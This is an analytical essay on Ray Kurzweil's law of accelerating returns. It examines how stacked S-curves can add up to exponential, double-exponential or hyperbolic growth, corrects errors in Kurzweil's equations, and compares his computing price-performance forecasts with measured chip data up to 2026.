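# The Law of Accelerating Returns: Stacked S-Curves, the Singularity and the Plateau After It

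## What does the law of accelerating returns claim?

The law of accelerating returns is Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially or faster, even though each individual technology eventually stops improving. Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that read print and recognise speech, began studying trends because an invention has to suit the world at the time it is finished, which may be several years after it is started. He set out the argument in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and expanded it into a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In both, he predicts a "singularity", a period of change so rapid that unaided humans cannot follow it.

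Kurzweil argues that people who look fifty years ahead tend to assume, wrongly, that the pace of the last few years will continue, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. His favourite example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many of them doubted a plan to finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would have taken ten thousand years, but if output doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth, with most of the work done near the end.

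### The argument step by step

1. *Better tools build the next tools.* Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and put them together with screwdrivers and wire. By 2002, as Kurzweil remarked in a talk on Edge, a designer chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. Each generation of tools shortens the work on the next, so the rate of progress rises.

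2. *Success attracts resources.* When a technology gives more for the money, people spend more on improving it. Computing in the 1940s amounted to a handful of projects; by 2005 the industry took in more than a trillion dollars a year, and research budgets had grown to match. Kurzweil treats this as a second level of growth, which raises the exponential rate itself.

3. *Each paradigm follows an S-curve.* "Paradigm" is Kurzweil's word for one technical approach to a task, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits for computing. A paradigm improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears a natural limit. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer hold the vacuum.

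4. *A paradigm shift renews growth.* Transistors already had a niche in radios when tubes ran out of room, and computing moved over to them. Kurzweil adds a motive: once people can see the end of one approach, the pressure to research another increases.

5. *The envelope curve is therefore exponential or faster.* The envelope is the overall curve that a succession of S-curves traces out. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in twentieth-century computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

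6. *Change will therefore outrun unaided humans.* Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would spend part of it making themselves more intelligent still.

These steps have different kinds of support. Better tools and bigger budgets are mechanisms that give a reason to expect acceleration while a paradigm can still improve, but they don't guarantee that a successor will be ready when it reaches its limits. Kurzweil infers that one will be ready from the historical record, chiefly from four transitions between computing paradigms. The last step also assumes that machines will come to think as well as people do. Kurzweil grants that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient for this, since someone must also find the software.

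Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as the growth of Australia's rabbit population did. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the order it has already built up, which supplies tools for the next stage, and the variety of its surroundings, which supplies new options. For technology, the variety comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. This is a fair answer if the concern is running out of ideas, but it doesn't address matter and energy. Kurzweil acknowledges this and expects physical limits to become significant "within a couple of centuries".

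The law covers more than computers. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which the first cells took billions of years to emerge and the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took only tens of millions. He also gives two doubling times, which readers often confuse. The *paradigm-shift rate*, his measure of the overall pace of innovation, doubles about every ten years. The *price-performance* of information technology, or how much output a fixed sum buys, doubled about every year when he wrote.

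### Four shapes of growth

People often use "exponential" to mean just "fast", but the argument depends on distinctions that this usage hides. In the table, each quantity starts at 1 and t is time in years.

| Growth | Formula | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(t/10) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 2.1 billion | about 9 × 10^307 |
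| Hyperbolic | 100/(100 − t) | 1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2 | no finite value |
| Logistic | 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t/10)) | 1 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 7.48 | 24.4 | 91.2 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each equal period, so the doubling time stays fixed, here at ten years. In double exponential growth, the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. The double exponential quantity in the table doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third. Kurzweil sees this pattern in computing, where he finds that the doubling time fell from three years to two and then to one over the twentieth century. Double exponential growth produces extremely large values, but they remain finite at every date.

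Hyperbolic growth has no finite value at year 100. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. It is the slowest of the four for the first fifty years, so how dramatic growth looks is not a reliable guide to its type.

Logistic growth is the standard S-curve. It approaches a *ceiling*, here 100, and never passes it. Its *saturation* is the share of the ceiling it has reached. It grows fastest in absolute terms at its *inflection point*, which comes at half the ceiling, after about 66 years in this example. For the first thirty years it nearly matches the exponential, reaching 7.48 when the exponential reaches 8. Someone with slightly noisy data from those years could not tell which curve the data followed.

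### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known numerical claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, it is twice the 2000 rate in 2010, four times in 2020 and 1,024 times in 2100.

To get his total, count each decade at the rate with which it closes:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

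This counts too much, since the pace reaches 1,024 only at the very end of the century. Continuous growth calls for an integral instead:

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

His companion claim, that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years, uses the same shortcut. Ten years at a rate of 2, ten at 4 and five at 8 add up to exactly 100. The integral gives about 67, and a full century of progress takes 30 years. The shortcut inflates the totals by a third to a half, but correcting it delays the milestone by only five years, which is too little to change the mind of anyone who found the original claim credible.

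The ten-year doubling is a much weaker point. In the notes to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derives it from the time inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population: 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio and 7 for the World Wide Web. Between the mobile phone and the Web, the adoption time fell by 7.4% a year, which halves it in about nine years. Kurzweil extends that rate through the twenty-first century, gets eleven doublings, and concludes that the pace of progress in 2100 will be about 2,000 times that in 2000.

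Kurzweil's own figures for the longer record, from radio to the Web, show adoption time falling by an average of only 1.6% a year. That is 79% over a century, so the pace rose about fivefold, whereas ten doublings would have raised it a thousandfold. If the 1.6% rate continued, the twenty-first century would hold roughly 240 years of progress, which is more than 100 but far less than 20,000. Kurzweil could argue that the latest rate is the right one to use because the fall has been speeding up. That may be so, but the latest rate comes from a single pair of inventions, and adoption time measures how quickly people take up a product, which is at best a proxy for how quickly people invent things.

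Extending the doubling backwards raises the same problem. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from a technology-policy centre, points out that if progress doubles every decade, there must have been as much progress from 1992 to 2002 as in all of earlier human history. "That just can't be right," the post concludes. Slower doubling in the past would avoid this result, but then the ten-year doubling would describe only the recent rate of progress.

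Another criticism rests on a misreading of the curve's shape. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes this to mean that the intervals keep halving, and objects that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If they did, growth would be hyperbolic: the intervals would add up to 28 years, and infinite progress would arrive in 2028. But when the pace merely doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals keep shrinking, but by less each time, and their sum has no limit. Kurzweil's two numbers fit the start of either series, which helps to explain the misreading.

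### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. The usual example is the function 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and exceeds any number as x shrinks towards zero. Hyperbolic growth reaches such a point, but exponential and double exponential growth never do.

Kurzweil's curve is therefore not singular in the mathematical sense, as he acknowledges. He uses "singularity" for the "nearly vertical phase" of growth, when progress would look infinite to people living through it although the rates "remain finite". An appendix to the book mentions equations that do reach infinity at a fixed date, but he sets them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to square with finite matter and energy. The point where an exponential curve seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph, and redrawing it over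 a longer period moves the bend. The shape of the curve therefore cannot supply Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces the date largely to a projection of when computer hardware will cross a chosen threshold, based on a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt human society.

Other writers use "the singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He thought that without it, fast progress would produce only a glut of technology that nobody properly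 absorbed.

Vinge also gave the word its fourth sense, a limit to prediction, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded". John von Neumann had come close to this idea in the 1950s. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Kurzweil prints this as a quotation from von Neumann, but the wording is Ulam's summary. Vinge suspects that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge about prediction, since he thinks people today can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

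According to LessWrong, a discussion site where AI is a major topic, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these views into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Evidence for one school may have no bearing on the others. A steady exponential fall in computer prices supports Kurzweil's school but is little help in judging whether a machine could redesign itself. A self-improving machine might also appear in a decade when most other technologies were not advancing.

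### Three claims about a plateau

The obvious objection to all this is that growth levels off. It can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

Everyone in the debate agrees that individual technologies level off, including Kurzweil, who wrote in 2001 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would end no later than 2019. His argument predicts such stalls, so pointing to one does not refute it.

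A plateau can mean that the whole sequence flattens before anything singular happens, because no successor arrives or each successor brings less than the one before. This is the disputed claim. Vinge described how this might look: engineers fail to automate the growing complexity of design, the hardware curves level off, and people are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. Kurzweil denies that any such plateau will happen this century.

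It can also mean that nearly all of a long future lies on a *final plateau*, a lasting state in which technology has stopped improving appreciably. Whether this is true depends on physics and on how long civilisation survives. It is compatible with everything Kurzweil says about the next hundred years, and he estimates the universe's capacity at about 10^90 calculations per second, which is vast but finite. If growth continues for another three centuries and civilisation lasts a million years, the remaining period of growth, including the singularity, would fill 0.03% of that time.

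## When does a series of S-curves add up to an exponential?

In the fifth step of his argument, Kurzweil infers from a succession of S-curves that their envelope grows exponentially or faster. This doesn't follow from the S-curves alone, because the envelope's shape also depends on how much higher each new ceiling is and how soon each successor arrives. The envelope can be a straight line, an exponential, a larger S-curve, or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

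### Ceilings and spacing

Suppose a technology's performance starts at 1, and every 20 years a new paradigm lifts it to a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the one before. A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings, so the envelope doubles about every two years. In general:

doubling time = years between successors / log₂(new ceiling / old ceiling)

The envelope is exponential when the doubling time stays the same from one paradigm to the next. If the doubling time increases, growth is slower than exponential. For example, if paradigms still come every 20 years but raise the ceiling by factors of 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10, the doubling time goes from 2 years to 2.4, 3, 4.1 and 6. Even the weakest paradigm improves performance tenfold, but performance after a century is about 110,000 times lower than it would have been with a constant factor of 1,000.

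The table shows the height of the envelope for six series, counting only paradigms that have reached their ceiling.

| How ceilings rise | Years between successors | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 80 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1,000 each time | 20 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 | 10^15 |
| ×1,000, 300, 100, 30, 10 | 20 | 10^3 | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^7 | 9 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^9 |
| +1,000 each time | 20 | 1,001 | 2,001 | 3,001 | 4,001 | 5,001 |
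| ×2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 … | 20 | 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.48 |
| ×1,000 each time | 20, 10, 6.7, 5, 4 … | 10^3 | 10^9 | 10^30 | 10^90 | 10^246 |
| ×1,000 each time | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 … | 10^3 | no finite value | – | – | – |

An endless series of better paradigms does not guarantee exponential growth. If each ceiling is 1,000 units above the last, growth is linear. If the first paradigm doubles performance and each successor brings half the percentage gain of the one before, performance never reaches five times its starting level. Delays between paradigms also slow growth. If a paradigm lifts performance a thousandfold in 20 years and no replacement arrives for another 20, the average doubling time rises from two years to four.

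Shorter intervals have the opposite effect, and a small difference in how they shrink determines whether growth stays finite. If the first interval is 20 years and each one after it is half as long, as doubling times are in hyperbolic growth, infinitely many S-curves fit into 40 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a mechanism for this that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If machines did all the work of designing faster machines, each doubling of their speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year and the third six months, speed would become infinite after four years. But if the intervals shrink as 20/1, 20/2, 20/3 years and so on, their sum has no limit. Only 82 paradigms are complete after a century, and the envelope, though enormous, is finite at every date.

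Ord proves that any quantity that rises in steps reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the intervals between steps have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary, so even explosively growing steps produce no singularity if the intervals shrink only as 1/n. If the intervals shrink as 1/n^1.01, even tiny, diminishing steps produce one, provided their sum is still unlimited.

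In Kurzweil's account, the interval between paradigms halves every decade rather than with every paradigm, so the number of completed paradigms grows exponentially but is finite at any date. If each paradigm raises the ceiling by the same factor, even as they come faster, the envelope is a double exponential, which fits his claim about computing. But there may be a shortest possible interval, because factories take time to build and experiments take time to run. If that interval were one year and each paradigm raised the ceiling a thousandfold, the envelope would eventually become an ordinary exponential that doubled about every five weeks.

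Growth that relies on ever-faster successors is also easy to interrupt. Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) model a city whose resources rise in proportion to N^β, where N is its population and β is greater than 1. In the equation, N reaches infinity at a finite date. Real resources run out first, so the city stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation, which the model does not generate, restarts its growth. The time available for the next innovation shrinks as 1/N^(β−1). At β = 1.2, a city ten times larger must innovate about 1.6 times as often.

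Wong and Bartlett (2022) apply the model to whole civilisations in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* and argue that growth fails once an innovation takes longer than the time available. They add that the intervals have an infinite sum when β is between 1 and 2, so a civilisation could in theory keep up forever. That holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. If the population doubles in each cycle, the intervals shrink by a constant factor and have a finite sum for any β above 1. With β = 1.2 and a first interval of 20 years, the infinite series would total about 155 years.

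### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil also offers a mathematical model, in a sidebar to the 2001 essay, but it does not derive the envelope from S-curves. It contains no paradigms or ceilings. Its variables are V, the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

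V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), an ordinary exponential.

To explain why the doubling time itself has fallen, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which he takes to grow exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V. With the constants collected into k, and r as the growth rate of spending:

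dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows that knowledge grows at the rate k·e^(rt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that growth from time 0 to time t gives:

W = W₀ exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

Kurzweil's premises lead to a double exponential, as he says, but the solution he prints has a different form, a constant times (a^(bt))^(ct). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so (a^(bt))^(ct) equals a^(bc·t²). The growth rate of this formula is 2bc·ln(a)·t, which rises linearly, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises exponentially.

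If t counts decades, a quantity that follows 2^(t²) doubles once in the first decade, then three, five and seven times in the next three, and 100 times in a century. The double exponential tabulated earlier doubles 1,023 times in the same period. The factor gained per decade does grow exponentially in the printed formula (2, 8, 32, 128), which may have misled him. Ord gives the same shape, e^(0.05t²), for something that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after.

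Kurzweil published the correct solution four years later in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) still repeats the error, calling exp(Ct²) a double exponential. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small arms, treats the two shapes as rival models.

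The spending term has a more serious problem. In the model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending. The curve that Kurzweil fits to twentieth-century computers is a true double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth rate of Kurzweil's curve rises 3.4-fold over the century. If growth rate were proportional to spending, as the model assumes, spending should also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. The rise Kurzweil reports, from a handful of projects to a trillion-dollar industry, was far larger. Under the model, even a thousandfold rise in spending would have cut a doubling time of four years to a day and a half. To match his curve, the growth rate would have to follow roughly the sixth root of spending. The sixth root of an exponential is still an exponential, so the curve would keep its shape, but spending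 would speed up growth far less than the model assumes.

Sandberg asks why spending (N) should grow independently of knowledge (W). If knowledge makes the economy richer, N should rise with W. In the simplest case N is proportional to W, so that dW/dt = kW², and knowledge grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's second step, that success attracts resources, leads to hyperbolic growth if taken literally. He gets a double exponential only by fixing the growth of spending in advance. His objection to infinite knowledge doesn't settle which model is better, because a double exponential also eventually passes every finite limit and, as Sandberg points out, an equation with a singularity may describe growth well until something outside the equation stops it.

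### Does knowledge grow in proportion to computing power?

The model assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, and small departures from proportionality change the outcome drastically. If a technology doubles every two years at the start and dW/dt is proportional to W, it improves by a factor of about 10^15 in a century. If dW/dt is instead proportional to W^0.9, the factor is about three million. If it is proportional to W^1.1, the technology reaches infinity in the twenty-ninth year.

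The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, although it comes later as the exponent approaches 1. Double exponential growth occupies a narrow band between exponential growth and growth that reaches a singularity, where dW/dt is proportional to something like W·log W. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil also arrives at this form, arguing that a network's value to each user is proportional to the logarithm of its size, so n users together gain n·log n. Ord thinks a similar form could describe researchers who benefit slightly from one another's work, but warns that duplicated effort or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily push growth out of the band.

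Kurzweil calls his assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) conservative, because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. A better transistor design, better wiring and pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished) each make a computer faster by some factor. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what follows if all knowledge behaves this way, so that V = e^W. If computers produce the knowledge, the result is a singularity. But if a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law without any feedback from computers. An exponential record is therefore no evidence that better computers were speeding up the research. Moravec judged V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often make old ones obsolete and searching a growing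 stock of knowledge takes computation.

It is also unclear what W measures, because nobody has a unit for knowledge of how to build computers that doesn't depend on the computers people build with it. If we infer W from V, then V = c₁W is true by definition, and the other premise becomes dV/dt ∝ V, which is the exponential growth the model was meant to explain.

Many economists assume that ideas get harder to find. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, which Ord describes, existing knowledge contributes to new knowledge with an exponent below 1. Constant research effort then produces growth slower than any exponential. Exponentially growing effort produces exponential growth in the long run, but never double-exponential growth.

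### Putting the ceilings back

Kurzweil's equations keep producing growth because they assume that more knowledge always makes computers better at the same rate. A ceiling, K, removes that assumption:

dW/dt = kW(1 − W/K)

With K fixed, this is logistic growth. If new paradigms raise K exponentially, W grows exponentially too, but in the long run it can't grow faster than K. Suppose that feedback alone would double W every two years, while new paradigms double K only every ten. W then settles at 80% of K and doubles every ten years. Stronger feedback would bring W closer to K but wouldn't make it grow faster in the long run.

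Technologies can also work side by side instead of replacing one another, as Kurzweil's examples of wiring and pipelining do. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about this case. They take the product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time and α, which must be at least 2, is the spacing between inflection points. The product goes through three phases:

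- Up to x = 0, every factor grows roughly as e^x, so the product grows as e^(kx).
- Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²]. Its growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily.
- After the last inflection point, the product lies between ¼ and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and each factor drops out of the sum as it saturates. If five technologies would each double performance every ten years on their own, together they double it every two years. As they saturate one by one, the doubling time lengthens to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 years, and growth stops when the last one saturates. The exponent contains a squared term, as in Kurzweil's misprinted solution, but with the opposite sign, so the growth rate falls linearly instead of rising.

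The growth rate stays up only if a new factor starts growing whenever an old one saturates. Ge and colleagues allow for one such arrival in the version they fit to AI data, where a new technology multiplies performance by a factor that rises from 1 to 1 + γ. If such technologies arrived regularly, the doubling time would be α/log₂(1 + γ), the same rule as for stacked ceilings. They acknowledge that whether technologies multiply in this way needs much more testing.

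If contributions add up instead, exponential growth requires each new S-curve to be larger than the last by a constant factor. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of logistic curves to counts of notable AI systems and AI papers, and forecasts that the current wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another. But any finite sum of logistic curves levels off, whatever the data, so the fit can estimate when the wave would fade but not whether it will. Counts of systems and papers are also a poor measure of what the systems can do.

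All of these models take the successor paradigms as given, and Kurzweil's forecasts require many of them. In 2001 he projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049, a ten-billion-fold rise in 26 years. If each paradigm multiplies computing power per dollar by 1,000, that rise takes three or four paradigms, or one about every eight years, and more would have to follow for the law to keep holding. Whether engineers can find such large improvements that often is an empirical question about particular technologies.

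## Has computing followed the predicted curve?

As Kurzweil argues, computing has become exponentially cheaper since about 1945, through several changes of technology. Until about 2005, the rate of improvement also tended to rise. Improvement has continued since then, but more slowly than he forecast. By 2023, a fixed sum bought between 25 and 200 times less computing than his published curve predicted.

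### The 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence in 2001 was a chart of 49 "famous calculators and computers". It runs from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to personal computers with integrated circuits. For each machine he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. Exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his points curved upwards. He took his falling doubling times from this chart: three years until 1950, two until 1966 and about one by 2000.

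A "calculation" on such a chart has to cover very different things. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) describes an 1889 government test in which the census tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds, and could only count them. The measure also leaves out memory, reliability and software. Kurzweil himself cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

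Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives no rule for choosing the machines other than that they were famous. In *moores law over 125 years* (2023), the investor Steve Jurvetson, who has extended the chart, describes each point as the price-performance frontier of its day. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) labels its updated chart "best achieved price-performance". A chart of records can only go up, and it omits every machine that was poor value, so it looks smoother than the market buyers faced. This selection could bias the growth rate somewhat, but it could not produce the chart's rise of more than a hundred-trillion-fold over the century.

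### Growth from one paradigm to the next

Nordhaus offers an independent check. He collected data on 253 devices and set one unit of computing power at the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. He used harder tests for later machines, linked the tests into a single index, and counted operating costs as well as the purchase price. To check whether linking the tests had distorted the index, he timed an ordinary Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this measure it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in his index.

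The table compares the doubling times implied by Nordhaus's statistical estimates with those of Kurzweil's fitted curve, whose formula appeared in the previous section.

| Period | Nordhaus | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | more than 100 years | 3.1 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
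| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the years before 1945. Kurzweil's curve rises about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945, whereas Nordhaus finds an early trend too weak to distinguish from zero. Nordhaus warns that his early data are crude, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size could not hide a 25,000-fold rise. The choice of machines probably explains part of the difference, since Kurzweil's list includes exceptional wartime computers, while most offices still used adding machines. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

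The two series agree much better after 1945. Computing per dollar kept doubling at least every few years while engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. This is strong evidence that growth can outlast the technology that started it, but it comes from fewer cases than Kurzweil suggests. Two of his four transitions between paradigms, to relays and then to vacuum tubes, took place by the early 1940s, when the data are poor and the two series conflict. Only the transitions to transistors and to integrated circuits fall in the well-measured period.

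In Nordhaus's figures, the decade of fastest growth, 1985–1995, also came long after the last of these transitions. He writes that the large gains of the three decades before 2006 came from "a largely unchanged core architecture", so although paradigm changes may keep growth going, they do not explain when it was fastest.

### Did the growth rate rise?

Nordhaus's figures show growth speeding up, but less smoothly than on Kurzweil's curve, where each doubling is a little quicker than the last. The growth rate jumped in the mid-1940s, declined until the 1980s and jumped again around 1985. The cost of computing fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that (both are logarithmic rates), which shortened the doubling time for computing per dollar from 1.9 years to 1.1. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period in the 1960s and 1970s.

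In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the shape of the curve directly. They used six measures of performance: storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Like Kurzweil, they included only record-setting machines, partly to avoid having to track every technology. They fitted four curves to each series: a simple exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, Kurzweil's double exponential and a hyperbola.

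The simple exponential failed for all six measures. The joined exponentials did best by a small margin, followed by the hyperbola and then the double exponential, but Nagy and colleagues judged the differences too small to rank the three with any confidence. The results therefore strongly support long-run acceleration up to the early 2000s, but not Kurzweil's formula for it. All the curves pass close to the same points, so the choice matters little for describing the past, but they diverge enormously when extended by a few decades.

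### The forecasts for 2023 and after

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, 5 × 10^16 in 2025 and 10^17 in 2026, by then doubling every ten to eleven months. In 2001 he estimated the capacity of one human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and in 2005 he halved that estimate. He expected $1,000 to buy either capacity in about 2023, and his curve does pass the two levels within a year of each other.

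Comparing this with real chips requires choosing a *precision*, the number of binary digits (bits) in each number the chip handles. An 8-bit operation takes much less circuitry and energy than a 32-bit one and is often good enough for a neural network. Kurzweil anticipated this in his figures from 2000 onwards, which assume neural-network calculations. He expected these to cost at least 100 times less than an ordinary processor's calculations, so the fairest comparison is with the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips specialise in.

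The 2023 figures below come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a LessWrong post that defends Kurzweil's curve, and from its comments. The 2025 figures come from *chip performance per dollar*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch multiplies operations by their bit width, so dividing its totals by eight gives 8-bit operations.

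| Year | Chip | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit, general-purpose | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210-fold |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit, neural-network | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26-fold |
| 2023 | Google TPU v5e | 8-bit, neural-network | 8.3 × 10^13 | 130-fold |
| 2025 | Average AI chip sold | 8-bit, neural-network | 1.8 × 10^14 | 290-fold |
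| 2025 | Google TPU v6e | 8-bit, neural-network | 4.5 × 10^14 | 110-fold |

These are peak speeds, and the price of the TPU v5e is an estimate. Epoch's price for the v6e is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Converting the prices to 2000 dollars would nearly halve the shortfalls, but pricing whole computers instead of bare chips and cards would widen them.

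Kurzweil's factor of 100 was a guess about future hardware. On the RTX 4090, the actual gain from moving to 8-bit neural-network arithmetic is eightfold. Applying the factor of 100 to the card's general-purpose figure would raise it to 5 × 10^15, only half of what the curve gives, and applying it to the 8-bit figures would count the same advantage twice. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since Kurzweil's book, finds that even his own newer data fall short of the 2023 forecast by two orders of magnitude.

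Growth has also slowed, though Kurzweil predicted it would speed up. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, whereas his old curve rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. An 11,200-fold gain in eighteen years means one doubling every sixteen months, the figure he now gives. In 2001 he gave twelve months and expected it to keep falling. He describes the new chart as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. In 2012 he had still called the trend "better than exponential", in a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a critique by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

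Other estimates suggest even slower progress. In the LessWrong comments, a former chip designer points out that the first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next nine and the latest eleven, which correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) dashboard showed the same figure in November 2026. Epoch had earlier estimated 2.1 years for machine-learning chips.

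Epoch's short series is uneven. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives much the same overall rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years.

The LessWrong post argues that such estimates are too pessimistic because a short period captures only one paradigm, graphics processors, as it starts to flatten. The post predicts that a new paradigm will restore the old curve and make computing roughly 1,000 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030, compared with about ten times under an exponential forecast. The argument is reasonable in principle, since Nordhaus's slow decade after 1975 was followed by a very fast one. But a thousandfold gain in seven years requires growth of about 170% a year, and Epoch measured 49%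 for the first three years. The post also says that recent chips are still on trend, but the AMD card it adds to the chart delivers about 8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, well under a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives. That gap is easy to overlook because the chart covers more than twenty powers of ten.

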